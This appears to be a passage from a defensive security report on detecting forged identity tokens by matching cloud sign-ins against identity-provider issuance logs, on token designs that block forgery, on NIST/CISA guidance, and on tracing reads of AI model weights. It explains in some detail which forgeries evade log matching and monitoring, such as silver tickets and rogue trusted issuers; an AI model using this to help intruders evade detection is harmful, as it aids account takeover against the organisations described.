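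### The procedure

1. Choose a period and collect the service's records of sign-ins during it.
2. Collect the identity provider's issuance records for the same period, starting slightly earlier to include tokens issued just before it began.
3. Convert the usernames in both sets to the same form.
4. Set aside sign-ins that relied on an existing session, since these needed no new token.
5. For each remaining sign-in, look for an issuance record with the same token identifier. If the logs share no identifier, look for one with the same user and service at about the same time.
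6. Once an issuance record has explained one sign-in, don't let it explain another.
7. Investigate every sign-in that still has no match.

If the service accepts a token for up to *L* minutes after issue, and the two systems' clocks may differ by up to *c* minutes, then "about the same time" in step 5 means that a sign-in recorded at time *t* can match an issue recorded between *t* − *L* − *c* and *t* + *c*. For example, if *L* is five and *c* is one, a sign-in recorded at 03:12 can match an issue recorded from 03:06 to 03:13. The range extends past the sign-in because the identity provider's clock may be ahead of the service's.

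Step 6 matters when a forger signs in close to the time of a real login. If Meyer signs in at 09:00 and an intruder signs in as Meyer at 09:02, Meyer's one issuance record falls within the time range for both sign-ins. Matching the record to both would hide the forgery. Using it only once leaves one sign-in unmatched, although without a token identifier the investigator can't tell which of the two was false.

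### The records on a Windows network

When an employee signs in to Microsoft's cloud through AD FS, three systems normally write records. Windows gives each type of event a number.

| Record | Written by | Meaning | If the token is forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event 4769 | Domain controller | The AD FS server requested a Kerberos ticket | Usually absent |
| Event 1202 | AD FS | AD FS validated a new credential | Absent |
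| Event 1200 | AD FS | AD FS issued a valid token | Absent |
| Sign-in entry | Cloud service | The service accepted a token | Present |

Sygnia recommends searching for sign-ins that lack the three Windows events. An intruder inside the network might cause event 4769 by requesting a ticket, but would have to log in successfully at AD FS to produce the other two.

*The ‘Ghost’ in the Database* (Mathew, 2026) describes a test in which staff of the security company Mandiant forged a token for a Global Admin and Entra ID accepted it. Entra ID records such a token as a standard federated sign-in, so its log alone doesn't reveal the forgery. Mathew therefore tells defenders to check that log against the one kept by AD FS.

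The same comparison works for other services. For Amazon's cloud, MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Forged SAML Tokens* (2025) suggests looking for SAML sign-ins that have no matching login record at the identity provider.

### LogRhythm's test

LogRhythm, which sells log analysis software, tried the method on a network of its own and published the results in *Analysis and Detection of Golden SAML Attacks*. Its staff signed in to Office 365 with a forged token for a test user, then tried to write a rule that would raise an alarm.

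They found they needed only event 1200. Event 1202 records fresh credentials, so a rule that required it might raise a false alarm when Meyer opens the payroll application half an hour after logging in and gets a second token without typing a password.

The harder problem was that sign-in records far outnumbered issued tokens. One user's timeline showed many sign-ins but only one token, because Microsoft's cloud had placed a session cookie in the user's browser after the first sign-in, and later sign-ins used the cookie instead of a new token. LogRhythm considered searching back as far as a session could last, but according to Microsoft's documentation, a session could last more than 90 days. An issuance record that old would be poor evidence that a sign-in was genuine.

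LogRhythm's rule uses a field in the cloud's sign-in log called RequestType, whose value shows whether the sign-in required a SAML token. The rule raises an alarm when a token was required but AD FS has no event 1200 for that user.

The one exception was new users, who had 14 days to finish setting up their accounts. During that time, the field had the same value for both kinds of sign-in. The rule also had to link two forms of each username, because the cloud log used an email-style name and the Windows log put the network's name in front of the user's.

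The test showed that the comparison is practical, but LogRhythm didn't report how many forgeries the rule caught or how many false alarms it raised in a working company. The rule also depends on a field that Microsoft could change. It can catch an intruder only at the first sign-in, because later activity in the same session looks ordinary. If the company has lost the record of that sign-in, the rule can't detect the forgery.

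### What spoils the match

The most basic obstacle is that AD FS may not have been logging. In *A Golden SAML Journey*, a guide for users of Splunk's log-search software, LaFerrera warns that several necessary events are off by default and that events 1200 and 1202 don't exist before Windows Server 2016. Some versions and settings produce another issuance record, event 299, which the 2026 hunt plan uses. Turning on logging after a break-in doesn't recover the missing records. If a company has four AD FS servers and only three keep logs, every genuine login through the fourth will look like a forgery.

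Clock errors can also disrupt matching, as the security site trackr.live points out. LaFerrera's sample search groups Windows events that occur within two seconds of each other. If the domain controller's clock is five seconds off, the search will separate events that belong to the same genuine login. A wider time window avoids this but makes it more likely that the search will match a forger's sign-in to someone's real login.

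The sample search begins with the Windows events and looks for incomplete sets, so it would also miss a forgery that left no Windows events. A search for missing records has to begin with the sign-ins. LaFerrera presents the sample search only as a starting point and says companies will need to adapt it.

Records can also be lost. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-56155* (2026), the support page for the July flaw, notes that event logs can overwrite older entries when they reach their size limit. Intruders may also clear a log, which Windows records as event 1102, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Microsoft Active Directory Compromises*, guidance that several governments' cybersecurity agencies published in 2024. A copy of the log on a separate server protects against both kinds of loss, provided the intruder can't reach the copy.

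A shared token identifier would remove most of the uncertainty about times and names, but many applications never receive one. *Chai* (2026), a study of an AI system that searches software for misused cryptography, found that many SAML libraries pass the identifier to the calling program and leave that program to store and check it. Applications behind one widely used identity service never received the SAML token, so they had no identifier to log.

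Investigators then have to match by username, which can introduce other errors. LaFerrera's search removes the part of the username that identifies the organisation. In a company formed by a merger, that could leave two people called J. Meyer with the same username. The search could then match a forged sign-in under one person's name to a genuine login by the other, and miss the forgery.

### Ten false alarms for one forgery

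Even a small share of lost issuance records produces many false alarms. If a hypothetical company has 10,000 sign-ins a day, each requiring a new token, and its logs keep 99.9% of issuance records, about ten genuine sign-ins a day will have no matching record. On a day when an intruder signs in once with a forged token, staff will find about 11 mismatches, one of which is the forgery.

The result depends heavily on how complete the log is:

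| Share of issues recorded | Innocent mismatches that day | Chance that a given mismatch is the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 50% |

These figures apply only to the day of the forgery. If the company keeps 99.9% of its records and suffers one forgery in a year, its staff will see about 3,650 innocent mismatches that year and one caused by the forgery. By the time that one arrives, they may be used to closing these alarms without much thought.

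Better logging is the most direct remedy. A company can also start by examining mismatches from computers the user doesn't normally use. If nine in ten innocent mismatches come from the user's usual computers, setting those aside reduces the innocent mismatches from ten a day to one. The forgery will be among those left, unless the intruder also appears to be using one of the user's usual computers.

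Lost records often come in groups, because a server fails or stops forwarding its log for a while. Two hundred mismatches from one server within ten minutes probably have an innocent cause, and staff can investigate them together. Finding the fault doesn't rule out a forgery in the group, though, because a forged sign-in during those ten minutes would look like the rest.

### Other signs of a forged token

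A forged token may have odd contents, or the person using it may behave oddly. These signs can help staff decide which mismatches to investigate, and they sometimes expose a forgery when the issuance records are missing, but a careful forger can avoid most of them.

| Sign | Can a careful forger avoid it? |
|---|---|
| The token lasts unusually long | Yes, by copying the normal lifetime |
| The issuer, username or group memberships are wrong | Yes, by copying the details of a genuine token |
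| The token names the wrong service or none | Yes, by naming the right one |
| The same token identifier appears in two places | Yes, by making a new token for each sign-in |
| The browser or program has an unfamiliar name | Yes, because the sender supplies the name |
| The network address is unusual | Often, by using a server near the real user |
| The token claims a multifactor login that the multifactor provider didn't record | Only by altering that provider's log or passing its check |
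| The account reads unusual material or uses an unusual application | Partly, by working slowly and copying the user's habits |

Intruders are careless often enough that a token's contents are worth checking, even though whoever forges a token can make anything in it look normal. According to the government guidance on Active Directory, one popular tool for forging Kerberos login tickets gives them a default lifetime of ten years instead of the normal ten hours. MITRE suggests treating a SAML token that lasts more than an hour as suspicious, though each company has to adjust the limit to its own tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid want services to raise an alert immediately when a token names the wrong service or no service.

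Companies can also add an unusual field to genuine tokens and look for tokens without it. Sygnia recommends this but admits that an attacker can fake the field. An intruder who has seen a genuine token can copy it, so the field mostly helps against someone who stole the key and forged tokens from a standard template.

Signs recorded outside the token are harder to imitate. A forger can write in the token that Meyer passed a multifactor check, but can't put a matching entry in the multifactor provider's log without breaking into that provider too. An IP address inside the company's network is harder to get than one in the right city. A forger may also fail to copy the way an application normally uses a mailbox, which the State Department's Big Yellow Taxi rule checked.

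A defender may also notice the theft of the key. AD FS servers can log when someone exports a signing certificate, which administrators seldom have reason to do, and LogRhythm considers this the easiest stage of the attack to detect. But the lack of a record doesn't show that the key is safe. The team in the Mandiant test obtained the active key without touching the parts of the server that security software tends to watch most closely.

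### Where matching fails

Matching finds only tokens that the identity provider did not issue, so it can miss wrongly issued ones such as MagicWeb's. It can also miss an intruder who can't copy the signing key but can get AD FS to sign tokens with it, because AD FS may then log event 1200 as usual.

Investigators can also check whether each issued token followed a real login, and Mathew recommends looking for tokens that staff can't connect to one. This could expose some wrongly issued tokens, but it produces its own false alarms, because AD FS properly issues tokens to people who logged in earlier in the day. Mathew says the check works best when a company already knows each service's normal pattern.

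An intruder with administrator rights on an AD FS server may also configure it to trust a server the intruder runs, instead of stealing its signing key. Sygnia warns that this evades the matching search. AD FS records the change as events 307 and 510, so defenders should check those for unfamiliar names. A company that uses Entra ID without AD FS should check Entra ID for unknown identity providers.

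Some companies have a chain of identity providers, each of which accepts a token from the one before and issues its own. If an intruder forges a token for the first provider, the last may issue a genuine token in exchange, and the service's sign-in record will match that genuine token. Sygnia therefore recommends comparing the logs of each neighbouring pair of providers.

Whether investigators can find a forged Kerberos ticket by matching issue to use depends heavily on which system the forger has to contact. Grippo and Kholidy (2023), in *Detecting Forged Kerberos Tickets in an Active Directory Environment*, studied two kinds of forgery on a test network with a domain controller, one ordinary computer and a database server. A golden ticket, which is a forged login ticket, left a mismatch because the domain controller recorded a request for a service ticket (event 4769) but no earlier request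 for a login ticket (event 4768). A silver ticket is a forged ticket for a single service, such as the database, made with that service's own key. The intruder can present it to the service without contacting the domain controller, and the logs looked normal. To find one, investigators need the records of the computer that accepted the ticket, which many organisations don't collect.

Stolen tokens also pass, because the identity provider did issue them. If a thief signs in with a copy of Meyer's SAML token after Meyer has used it, one sign-in will be left without a match, because each issuance record can be matched only once. But a thief who copies Meyer's session cookie can continue the existing session, which creates no new sign-in to match.

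The comparison is reliable only if the logs are. Sophos describes how an agent on AD FS servers collects event 1200 records and sends them to Microsoft's cloud. Anyone who could insert a false record into that copy could make it look as though the server had issued a forged token. Investigators who suspect that an AD FS server was compromised should compare the copy with the server's original log and with the domain controller's log, which the intruder may not have been able to change.

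### Measured detection rates

Vendors and governments recommend this method because of how tokens work, and LogRhythm's test supports that reasoning. But no published work, including research from 2025 and 2026, appears to report how many forged tokens it finds in ordinary companies or how many false alarms it raises.

*Audit-LLM* (2024) used language models to examine the logs of 21 computers for five days while testers carried out four kinds of attack, including the use of forged web credentials. The system detected the forgery from cookies, session tokens and login details, but it did not match issuance records with sign-ins. The trial was also too small to establish a rate.

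Results from a broader detection system give some idea of the difficulty. According to *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of the system's alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. The figure was lowest, at 72.9%, for alerts about intruders first gaining access, partly because early signs of an attack can resemble harmless but unusual logins. These percentages don't measure how many attacks the system missed.

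Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, also measured missed attacks, using a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The simulation had 26 types of attack, and its scenarios included stolen sessions and the copying of AI model weights. Simple rules applied to one event at a time detected 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only 100 false alarms a day, the same rules detected 1%.

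Combining evidence from several logs worked much better. A system that added up weak signals about the same person, device or program found 49% of attacks with no more than ten false alarms a day. This supports comparing logs in general, but the overall rates don't measure how often the system would detect forged tokens. They are also optimistic, because the simulation logged every layer and normally included the identifiers needed to join records. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems found the test attackers only once within the limit of ten false alarms a day. At the invented company above, innocent mismatches alone would reach that limit.

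Using a language model to sort through the mismatches would save time, but the model could dismiss a real forgery. In Canale's experiments, language models removed 90% of the false alarms they reviewed but also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the real attacks. Strict limits on which alarms the model could close reduced the number of real attacks dismissed. A complete system with such limits found 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day, but only 17% when the attacks were of types not used to tune it.

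## Token systems that block or expose forgery

Comparing logs can reveal a forged token only after an intruder has used it. A cloud provider can also build its token system so that a forged token fails, works for fewer accounts or looks different from a genuine one. After the Storm-0558 intrusion, the Cyber Safety Review Board asked all the major US cloud companies how they protected their login systems. It then listed designs for the whole industry, each of which at least one large provider already used.

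The Board thought any of these designs would have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. But they work in very different ways, and most do little about stolen or wrongly issued tokens.

| Design | Token forged with a stolen key | Stolen token | Wrongly issued token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM storage | Stops the intruder copying the key | No effect | No effect |
| Automatic key rotation | Limits how long the key works | No effect | No effect |
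| One key per customer | Limits the key to one customer | No effect | No effect |
| Stateful checking | Blocks it | Blocks it once the issuer has cancelled it | Blocks it once the issuer has cancelled it |
| Signing each request | Removes the token, though a thief can still steal a user's key | Prevents reuse for a different action | No effect |
| Tokens bound to a device or session | Usually no effect | Blocks it unless the thief also controls the device | No effect |
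| Identifiers linking tokens to a login | Can expose it | Helps to trace it | Helps to trace it |
| Hidden issuer markers | Expose it until the forger learns to copy them | No effect | No effect |

### Keeping the key in a hardware security module

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds the signing key and makes the signatures itself. When J. Meyer logs in, the identity provider writes the token and sends it to the HSM, which returns a signature. The key never enters the identity provider's memory, so an intruder who copies everything on that server doesn't get the key.

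Microsoft thinks Storm-0558 most likely got its key after an operational error let the key leave the signing environment, perhaps in a crash dump. An HSM would have blocked that route, because the signing program would never have held the key, so a crash dump couldn't have contained it. But nobody has established how the theft happened, so an HSM might not have prevented it.

Keys in HSMs can also have copies elsewhere. Galluzzo and Regenscheid accept that a company may need the same key on several servers, or a backup for disaster recovery. They recommend encrypting each backup with another key that stays inside hardware, and having at least two people carry out any manual step.

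In the SolarWinds campaign, a hardware security module (HSM) would have stopped the intruders from copying victims' signing keys and forging tokens on their own computers. It would not necessarily have kept them out, because they had administrator rights and an HSM signs whatever the identity provider's server sends it, including tokens an intruder writes on that server.

The HSM would still have helped the defenders. An intruder who can't copy the key has to keep returning to the server to get signatures, which gives the defenders more chances to notice. Removing the intruder from the server also ends the forgery. With a copied key, the intruder can keep forging tokens from anywhere until services stop trusting that key.

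If the HSM keeps its own log, defenders can also compare it with the identity provider's. If the HSM recorded 10,000 token signatures in a day but the identity provider recorded issuing only 9,990 tokens, someone may have requested the other ten signatures directly from the HSM. This comparison would miss an intruder who worked through the identity provider's normal software, as with MagicWeb, because the two logs would match.

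The Board recognised that ordinary HSMs may be impractical for some very large systems, and considered isolated storage more important than the particular device. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe two alternatives. A server can have a small built-in secure processor, although this is usually less isolated than an HSM and has fewer security features. It can also use *confidential computing*, in which hardware protects part of the memory from the server's operating system. This can be faster or cheaper than an HSM, but it has a larger attack surface.

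### Replacing keys automatically

To rotate a key, the identity provider has to start signing with a new one, and services have to stop accepting the old one. Microsoft had stopped signing with the 2016 key, but its services still accepted it. The Board recommends frequent automatic rotation, for example every month, with a monitoring system that reports any failure.

If Storm-0558 stole the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, even yearly rotation would have made it useless before the 2023 intrusion. The rotation interval matters more when a thief uses the key immediately. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The table shows how often a thief could keep access that long if the theft happened at a random point in the key's life and services stopped accepting each old key on time.

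| Key replaced every | Average time the thief can use it | Chance of at least six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | None |
| 90 days | 45 days | 53% |
| Year | About 6 months | 88% |

These figures assume that the thief can't steal the next key. The SolarWinds intruders controlled some victims' networks for months, so they could have copied each new key. Rotating keys would have helped those victims mainly after they had removed the intruders.

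Rotation can also fail because some programs keep trusting old keys. An application may have saved a copy of the old signing certificate, and it may also run its own user sessions, which continue after the identity provider has revoked everything on its side (Wes, 2026, *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, an article in a commercial security newsletter). Wes describes a CISA test in which testers used a stolen refresh token to create a new credential for an application. The credential still worked after the defenders had dealt with the user's account.

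Wes therefore recommends measuring the time between the command to revoke access and the last request that succeeds. A company can rehearse this by rotating a key, then presenting an old token to each important service. The Board also wants providers to adopt OpenID's Shared Signals standard, which lets an identity provider warn other companies' services that a session may be unsafe.

Companies may put off rotating signing keys because a mistake can lock everyone out. Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys after an outage linked to manual rotation. Automation reduces that risk, but not all identity software offers it. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compares the open-source identity provider Keycloak with NIST's draft guideline. At the time, automatic rotation of signing keys was still on Keycloak's list of work to do.

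### One key for each customer

A provider can give each customer organisation its own signing key, so a thief who steals one key can open only that customer's accounts. Storm-0558 would then have needed 22 keys to read the mail of 22 organisations. But if Microsoft had kept all those keys in one place, a thief who reached one might have reached the rest.

This design also depends on the service checking which customer a key belongs to. Microsoft already had separate keys for consumers and businesses, but the separation failed because Exchange Online accepted any key on a combined list.

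A better design has the service choose the key according to the customer whose data is requested. If someone asks for State Department mail, the service fetches the State Department's public key and tries only that one. A token signed with any other key then fails the signature check, even if the developers forgot to check the key's authority separately. This design could also have stopped the Entra ID attack that Mollema described in 2025, because a token signed for the intruder's own tenant would not have matched the victim's key.

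Consumer accounts are harder to separate, since a provider is unlikely to keep a signing key for every Hotmail user. It could use a different key for each group of users, which would reduce the damage from one stolen key.

The victims of forged SAML tokens in the SolarWinds campaign already had separate keys, because each ran its own identity provider. The intruders had to steal a key from each victim, and Microsoft counted only about nine customers attacked with forged tokens. Separate keys probably helped keep that number low, although the intruders often had easier ways in.

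The Board also recommends that all of a provider's services use the same software to check tokens. Microsoft used a variety of libraries, which made it harder to check tokens consistently and to repair the fault quickly. But a missing check in shared code affects every service that relies on it, and the mail team's mistake came partly from assuming that a shared library was complete. Even so, a company can test one library much more thoroughly than a dozen, and needs to fix a fault only once.

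### Stateful checking at Google

Google redesigned its login system after Operation Aurora, the 2009 campaign that investigators later linked to Storm-0558. It now relies as much as possible on stateful tokens. When Google issues a credential, it assigns a unique identifier and records it in a database. When someone presents the credential, Google can look for that record and refuse access if there isn't one. A forger with the signing key can make a valid signature but can't add the record without also breaking into the database.

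Stateful checking is log matching carried out before access instead of afterwards. A lost record therefore locks out a real user, rather than causing a false alarm that staff may ignore, so the provider has a strong reason to keep its records complete.

Stateful checking would probably have been the most effective defence against Storm-0558. Exchange Online would have refused the first forged token because Microsoft had no record of issuing it, regardless of which key had signed it or how badly the mail software checked that key's authority. The check had to happen before the intruders exchanged their forged tokens for access tokens, because Microsoft's own software issued the access tokens and would have had records of them.

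Google uses stateful checking widely despite the extra load, which shows that a very large company can do so. Google still uses some stateless tokens, but it has shortened how long they are valid and automated key rotation where it could.

The introspection standard described earlier lets an outside service ask the issuer about a token, so the Board goes a little too far in saying that a cloud provider can't use stateful checking for outside services that rely on its logins. But both companies have to support the query, and the service then depends on the issuer for every check.

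The same difficulty would have limited its value in the SolarWinds campaign. The forged tokens appeared to come from identity providers on the victims' premises, so Microsoft's cloud would have had to query each victim's server. An intruder with administrator rights on that server could have added a false record or changed the reply.

A stolen token passes a stateful check until the issuer cancels it. In 2025, the Drift thief used genuine tokens to read some Google Workspace mailboxes, and searching Google's issuance records would not have revealed the theft. Once Google cancels a token, though, a service that checks the record each time will refuse it immediately.

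### Signing every request at Amazon and Oracle

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, avoids bearer tokens for many requests. Its method, Signature Version 4 or SigV4, works roughly as follows:

1. AWS gives each user or role a secret key, which the customer's program stores.
2. To make a request, the program uses the secret to calculate a signing key with a narrower purpose.
3. The program signs the request with that key and sends the signature, but not the secret.
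4. AWS makes the same calculation and accepts the request if the signatures match.

The signature covers one action. Someone who copied a request to read Meyer's spreadsheet could at most repeat it, not change it into a request for the payroll file. With an ordinary bearer token, the thief could open anything the token allowed.

SigV4 also has no single token-signing key that can impersonate every user. If Microsoft's mail system had worked this way, a thief with one user's secret could have entered only that user's account. But AWS needs the secret, or something calculated from it, to check each signature, so a thief who broke into the systems where AWS stores this data might still be able to forge signatures for many accounts. Oracle's cloud uses a public and private key pair for each customer. Oracle can check requests with the public key, which a thief can't use to sign them.

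SigV4's weak point is that an intruder who copies the customer's secret key from a laptop or a program's settings can sign new requests until someone disables the key. SigV4 is also designed for programs, so a person using a browser usually has to log in another way first, often with a SAML token from an employer.

That login would have left AWS customers open to the SolarWinds intruders' technique. Reiner's 2017 post on Golden SAML used AWS as an example. An intruder who presents a forged SAML token can receive real temporary credentials from AWS and use them to sign requests with valid signatures.

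### Binding a token to a device or session

A service can require proof that the person presenting a token is the one who received it. Meyer's laptop creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The identity provider puts a short fingerprint of the matching public key in Meyer's token. With each request, the laptop signs a message, and the service checks that the signature matches the fingerprint. A thief who has only the token can't sign the message. The Board recommends a standard for this called Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession, or DPoP.

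Binding works well against thieves who copy a token and use it elsewhere. It is weaker against malware on Meyer's laptop, which may be able to obtain the laptop's signature too. It does almost nothing against a forger who has the identity provider's signing key, because the forger can create a new key pair, put its fingerprint in the forged token and supply the required proof.

A service could close that gap by keeping its own list of each user's device keys and ignoring the fingerprint in the token. The forger would then need one of those private keys as well. But every service would have to register every user's devices, which gives up much of the convenience of single sign-on.

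Binding tokens to devices might have shortened the Storm-0558 investigation, though it would not have blocked the forged tokens. The Board notes that victims and responders spent a lot of time looking for stolen bearer tokens. If Microsoft had bound its tokens, investigators would have had good reason to doubt that the attackers were using stolen ones, and Britain's cyber agency might not have spent two days collecting phones and tablets.

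Binding might also have hindered Storm-0558's 2021 intrusion, in which the group captured an engineer's token and reused it to enter Microsoft's network. A bound token would not have worked on another computer, but the group had compromised the engineer's own device and might have used the token from there. If Microsoft is right that this intrusion led to the theft of the signing key, binding could have interrupted the attack two years before anyone discovered it.

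### Linking every token to one login

A user may log in once and use dozens of tokens during the day. An identity provider can create an identifier for the login and put it in every token that follows from it, including those that the user's programs get with a refresh token. If each service logs the identifier, investigators can use it to list everything that someone did with those tokens.

In 2023, the logs available to Microsoft's customers did not show how the intruders' tokens were related. With a common identifier, an investigator could have started from one suspicious email read, found the other tokens in the same chain and looked for the login that began it, but there was none. A shared identifier might have shortened the several days Microsoft's analysts took to conclude that the tokens they were looking for did not exist.

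A forger chooses the token's contents, including the identifier that links it to a login, so the identifier can't always reveal a forgery. An invented identifier matches no login, which exposes the forgery if someone checks. If the forger copies the identifier from one of Meyer's real logins, the forged token appears to come from that login. Investigators would then have to notice that one of the tokens with that identifier was used from an odd address or to open unusual files.

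A provider can use linking to respond automatically, though linking doesn't block anything by itself. When staff find that a thief has stolen one of Meyer's tokens, the provider can cancel every token from the same login. That includes new tokens the thief has obtained with a refresh token, which responders might otherwise miss.

### Hidden issuer markers

Some providers put a secret marker in their tokens so that they can recognise the ones they issued. A simple marker might be an unusual field or a particular pattern in the token identifier. A thief who has the signing key but doesn't know about the marker will produce tokens without it, and the provider can raise an alarm when one appears.

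The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the Storm-0558 intrusion without the State Department's help if it had looked for tokens that didn't match the way it makes its own. That seems reasonable, but a forger can copy any fixed marker from a genuine token, and we don't know how closely the group had studied Microsoft's. The Board describes markers only as a "canary in the coal mine" and warns that an adversary might reproduce them.

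A provider can make copying harder by calculating the marker from each token's contents and a second secret. The forger would then need both secrets, so the provider should store them separately. Outside services couldn't check the marker without the second secret, which would also let them make false markers.

Markers would have been harder to use in the SolarWinds cases. Each victim ran its own identity provider, usually with standard software, and would have had to add a marker and arrange for someone to check it.

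### Logs of access to the signing key

The Board also recommends that providers log every access to their signing keys and to the systems that hold them, and that they keep these logs while a key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires. Microsoft had no records that could show how or when Storm-0558 took its key.

Two years might have been too short in this case. The certificate for the 2016 key expired on 4 April 2021, so a company that counted from that date could have deleted the logs on 4 April 2023. Microsoft discovered the forged tokens twelve weeks later. The key was arguably still in active use because Microsoft's services accepted it, but a company that had forgotten about the key would probably not have counted that way. The Board adds that ten years or more may be appropriate for some especially valuable logs, and logs of access to signing keys seem to be good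 candidates.

### Forgery without a stolen key

Most of these designs assume that nobody can calculate a private signing key from the public one. A flaw in the mathematics of a signature method could make this possible, as could a powerful enough quantum computer, which Microsoft considered as a possible explanation in the Storm-0558 case. An attacker could then take an identity provider's public key from the web, calculate the private key and forge tokens without breaking into anything. An HSM would not help, and there would be no theft to detect. Rotation would help only if the calculation took longer than the key's life. Stateful checking could still refuse the tokens, and log matching could still find them, because both depend on the issuer's records. The lasting remedy would be a new signature method, such as one of those NIST published in 2024 to resist quantum computers. The identity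 provider and all its services would have to support it before they could safely stop using the old one.

### The NIST and CISA guideline

NIST (2026) announced the final version of its guideline on protecting tokens, NIST IR 8587, on 15 September 2026. NIST wrote it with CISA, partly in response to a US executive order (gHale, 2026, *Protecting Online Identity, Access Tokens*). The guideline is mainly for federal agencies and their cloud providers. CISA's Chris Butera said the aim was to ensure that a stolen or forged credential "can't become a foothold across the federal enterprise" (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *CISA, NIST Issue Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines*).

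The requirements depend on how much harm a breach of the system could do, which the US government rates as low, moderate or high. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports these rules from the final text:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Token lifetime | No more than one hour for access and identity tokens |
| Key rotation | At least every 90 days for high-impact systems, and within a year for others |
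| Key storage | Hardware-backed or isolated storage for moderate-impact systems and above |
| Signing | In an isolated environment for high-impact systems |
| Key scope | As narrow as is sensible. A key valid outside a federally authorised environment must not sign tokens inside one |
| Audience | Every token must name the service it is for, and services must reject any that do not |
| Logging | No tokens, or personal data from them, in logs |

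The draft set its limits on key life according to how a company used the key, including whether it served more than one customer. Mascellino reports that the final limits depend on the system's impact level. They are also looser than the monthly rotation the Board suggested. A 90-day limit would have retired the 2016 key years before the intrusion, but a thief who acted quickly could still have several weeks to use a new key.

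A service that copies Meyer's email address from the token into its log seems to break the rule on logging. The service could instead record an opaque identifier, which investigators could link to Meyer only with the account list. This protects employees' privacy without changing the entry's value as evidence of who opened the file.

The yearly limit alone would have retired the key Storm-0558 used, and the rule on scope would have kept a consumer key from giving access to government mail. Microsoft already had similar rules in 2023 but failed to follow them. It had planned to retire the key in March 2021, and its documentation told developers to check a key's authority.

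The final guideline is voluntary, though the draft noted that government policy or a contract could make it binding. The Board had recommended that CISA check every year which protections each major provider to the government uses and publish the results, naming any company that refuses to answer. Customers could then find out whether a provider follows the advice.

The guideline also leaves out some of the strongest designs. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, reports that it mainly covers tokens signed with a public and private key pair and discusses other systems only where relevant. The draft excluded stateful management and request authentication from its controls, so a provider could follow every rule in it without adopting Google's stateful checks or Amazon's signed requests. The final text covers AI agents that use signed tokens,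 but NIST and CISA are still working on guidance for the wider risks of giving agents access to systems.

Pogorelec also writes that, under the guideline, cloud providers protect their identity systems and signing keys, while customers set access policies and review permissions. A company that runs its own AD FS server has to do both jobs, as the victims of forged tokens in the SolarWinds campaign did.

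### What Microsoft has changed

In 2023, Microsoft blocked the stolen key and corrected the software that had accepted consumer keys for business accounts. It created the replacement signing keys in its business system, which it considered safer, and began improving its alerts for suspicious activity in its identity systems. That November, it launched a wider programme called the Secure Future Initiative.

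The Board still judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate in March 2024. It asked Microsoft's leaders to publish a plan with dates and to consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially. Board member Robert Joyce was more encouraging about the work under way. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024) credits Microsoft with "significant effort" to replace outdated technology and strengthen its basic security.

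By April 2025, Microsoft reported that it had moved its signing keys into hardware security modules (HSMs) and automated their rotation. Those changes address two of the main weaknesses in 2023, the key's poor protection and long life. But Microsoft still doesn't know how Storm-0558 obtained the key, so it can't show that it has closed that route.

They also don't fix services that check tokens badly. The Entra ID flaw that Mollema reported three months later was the same kind of mistake that had let attackers use a Hotmail key to get into government mail. To find others, Microsoft has to examine how each of its services checks tokens, including old services that few customers still use.

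Customers that still run AD FS get little benefit from the new HSMs in Microsoft's cloud, because their signing keys are on their own servers. The AD FS flaw that Microsoft fixed in July 2026 put those keys at risk. These customers can keep their keys in an HSM of their own, or move their logins to the cloud and retire the AD FS server.

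## Who read the model weights

A storage service handles a model's weights as a set of very large files, so reading them produces the same kind of access record as opening Meyer's spreadsheet. But the name in the record usually belongs to a service account, because programs do almost all of the reading. To find the person responsible, an investigator has to work out who started the program or who else could have used its token.

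Nobody has publicly documented a theft of model weights by forged token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed public case of weight theft by any method as of December 2025. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research institute, counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. It doesn't connect either leak with forged tokens. The lack of cases is only modestly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

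A rival's product wouldn't show that someone had copied the files, because a rival can imitate a model by distillation, which means sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to models including Claude and GPT. Distillation can leave records of the questions and answers, but it leaves no record of anyone reading the weights.

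### Where the weights are

RAND lists five settings where a developer has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, the developer's own use, the service it sells to the public, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. A training job saves the weights regularly and reads them back after a fault. Research and evaluation jobs load them to adjust or test the model. In a large public service, most reads come from the servers that answer users, since each has to load all or part of the weights before it can reply.

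These servers can be harder to protect than training machines. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that training tends to run on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, while developers spread the work of answering users over rented chips and shared data centres. The weight files also stay the same through millions of requests, so a thief has plenty of time to copy them in full.

The central store's log doesn't cover every copy. RAND warns about backups, files left over from training and copies a researcher meant to delete. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says developers' staff sometimes still keep weights on laptops, but expects this to become less common.

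A server that loads the weights at midnight may hold them in memory all day. An intruder who takes over that server at noon can copy them from memory, and the weight store's log will show only the ordinary midnight read.

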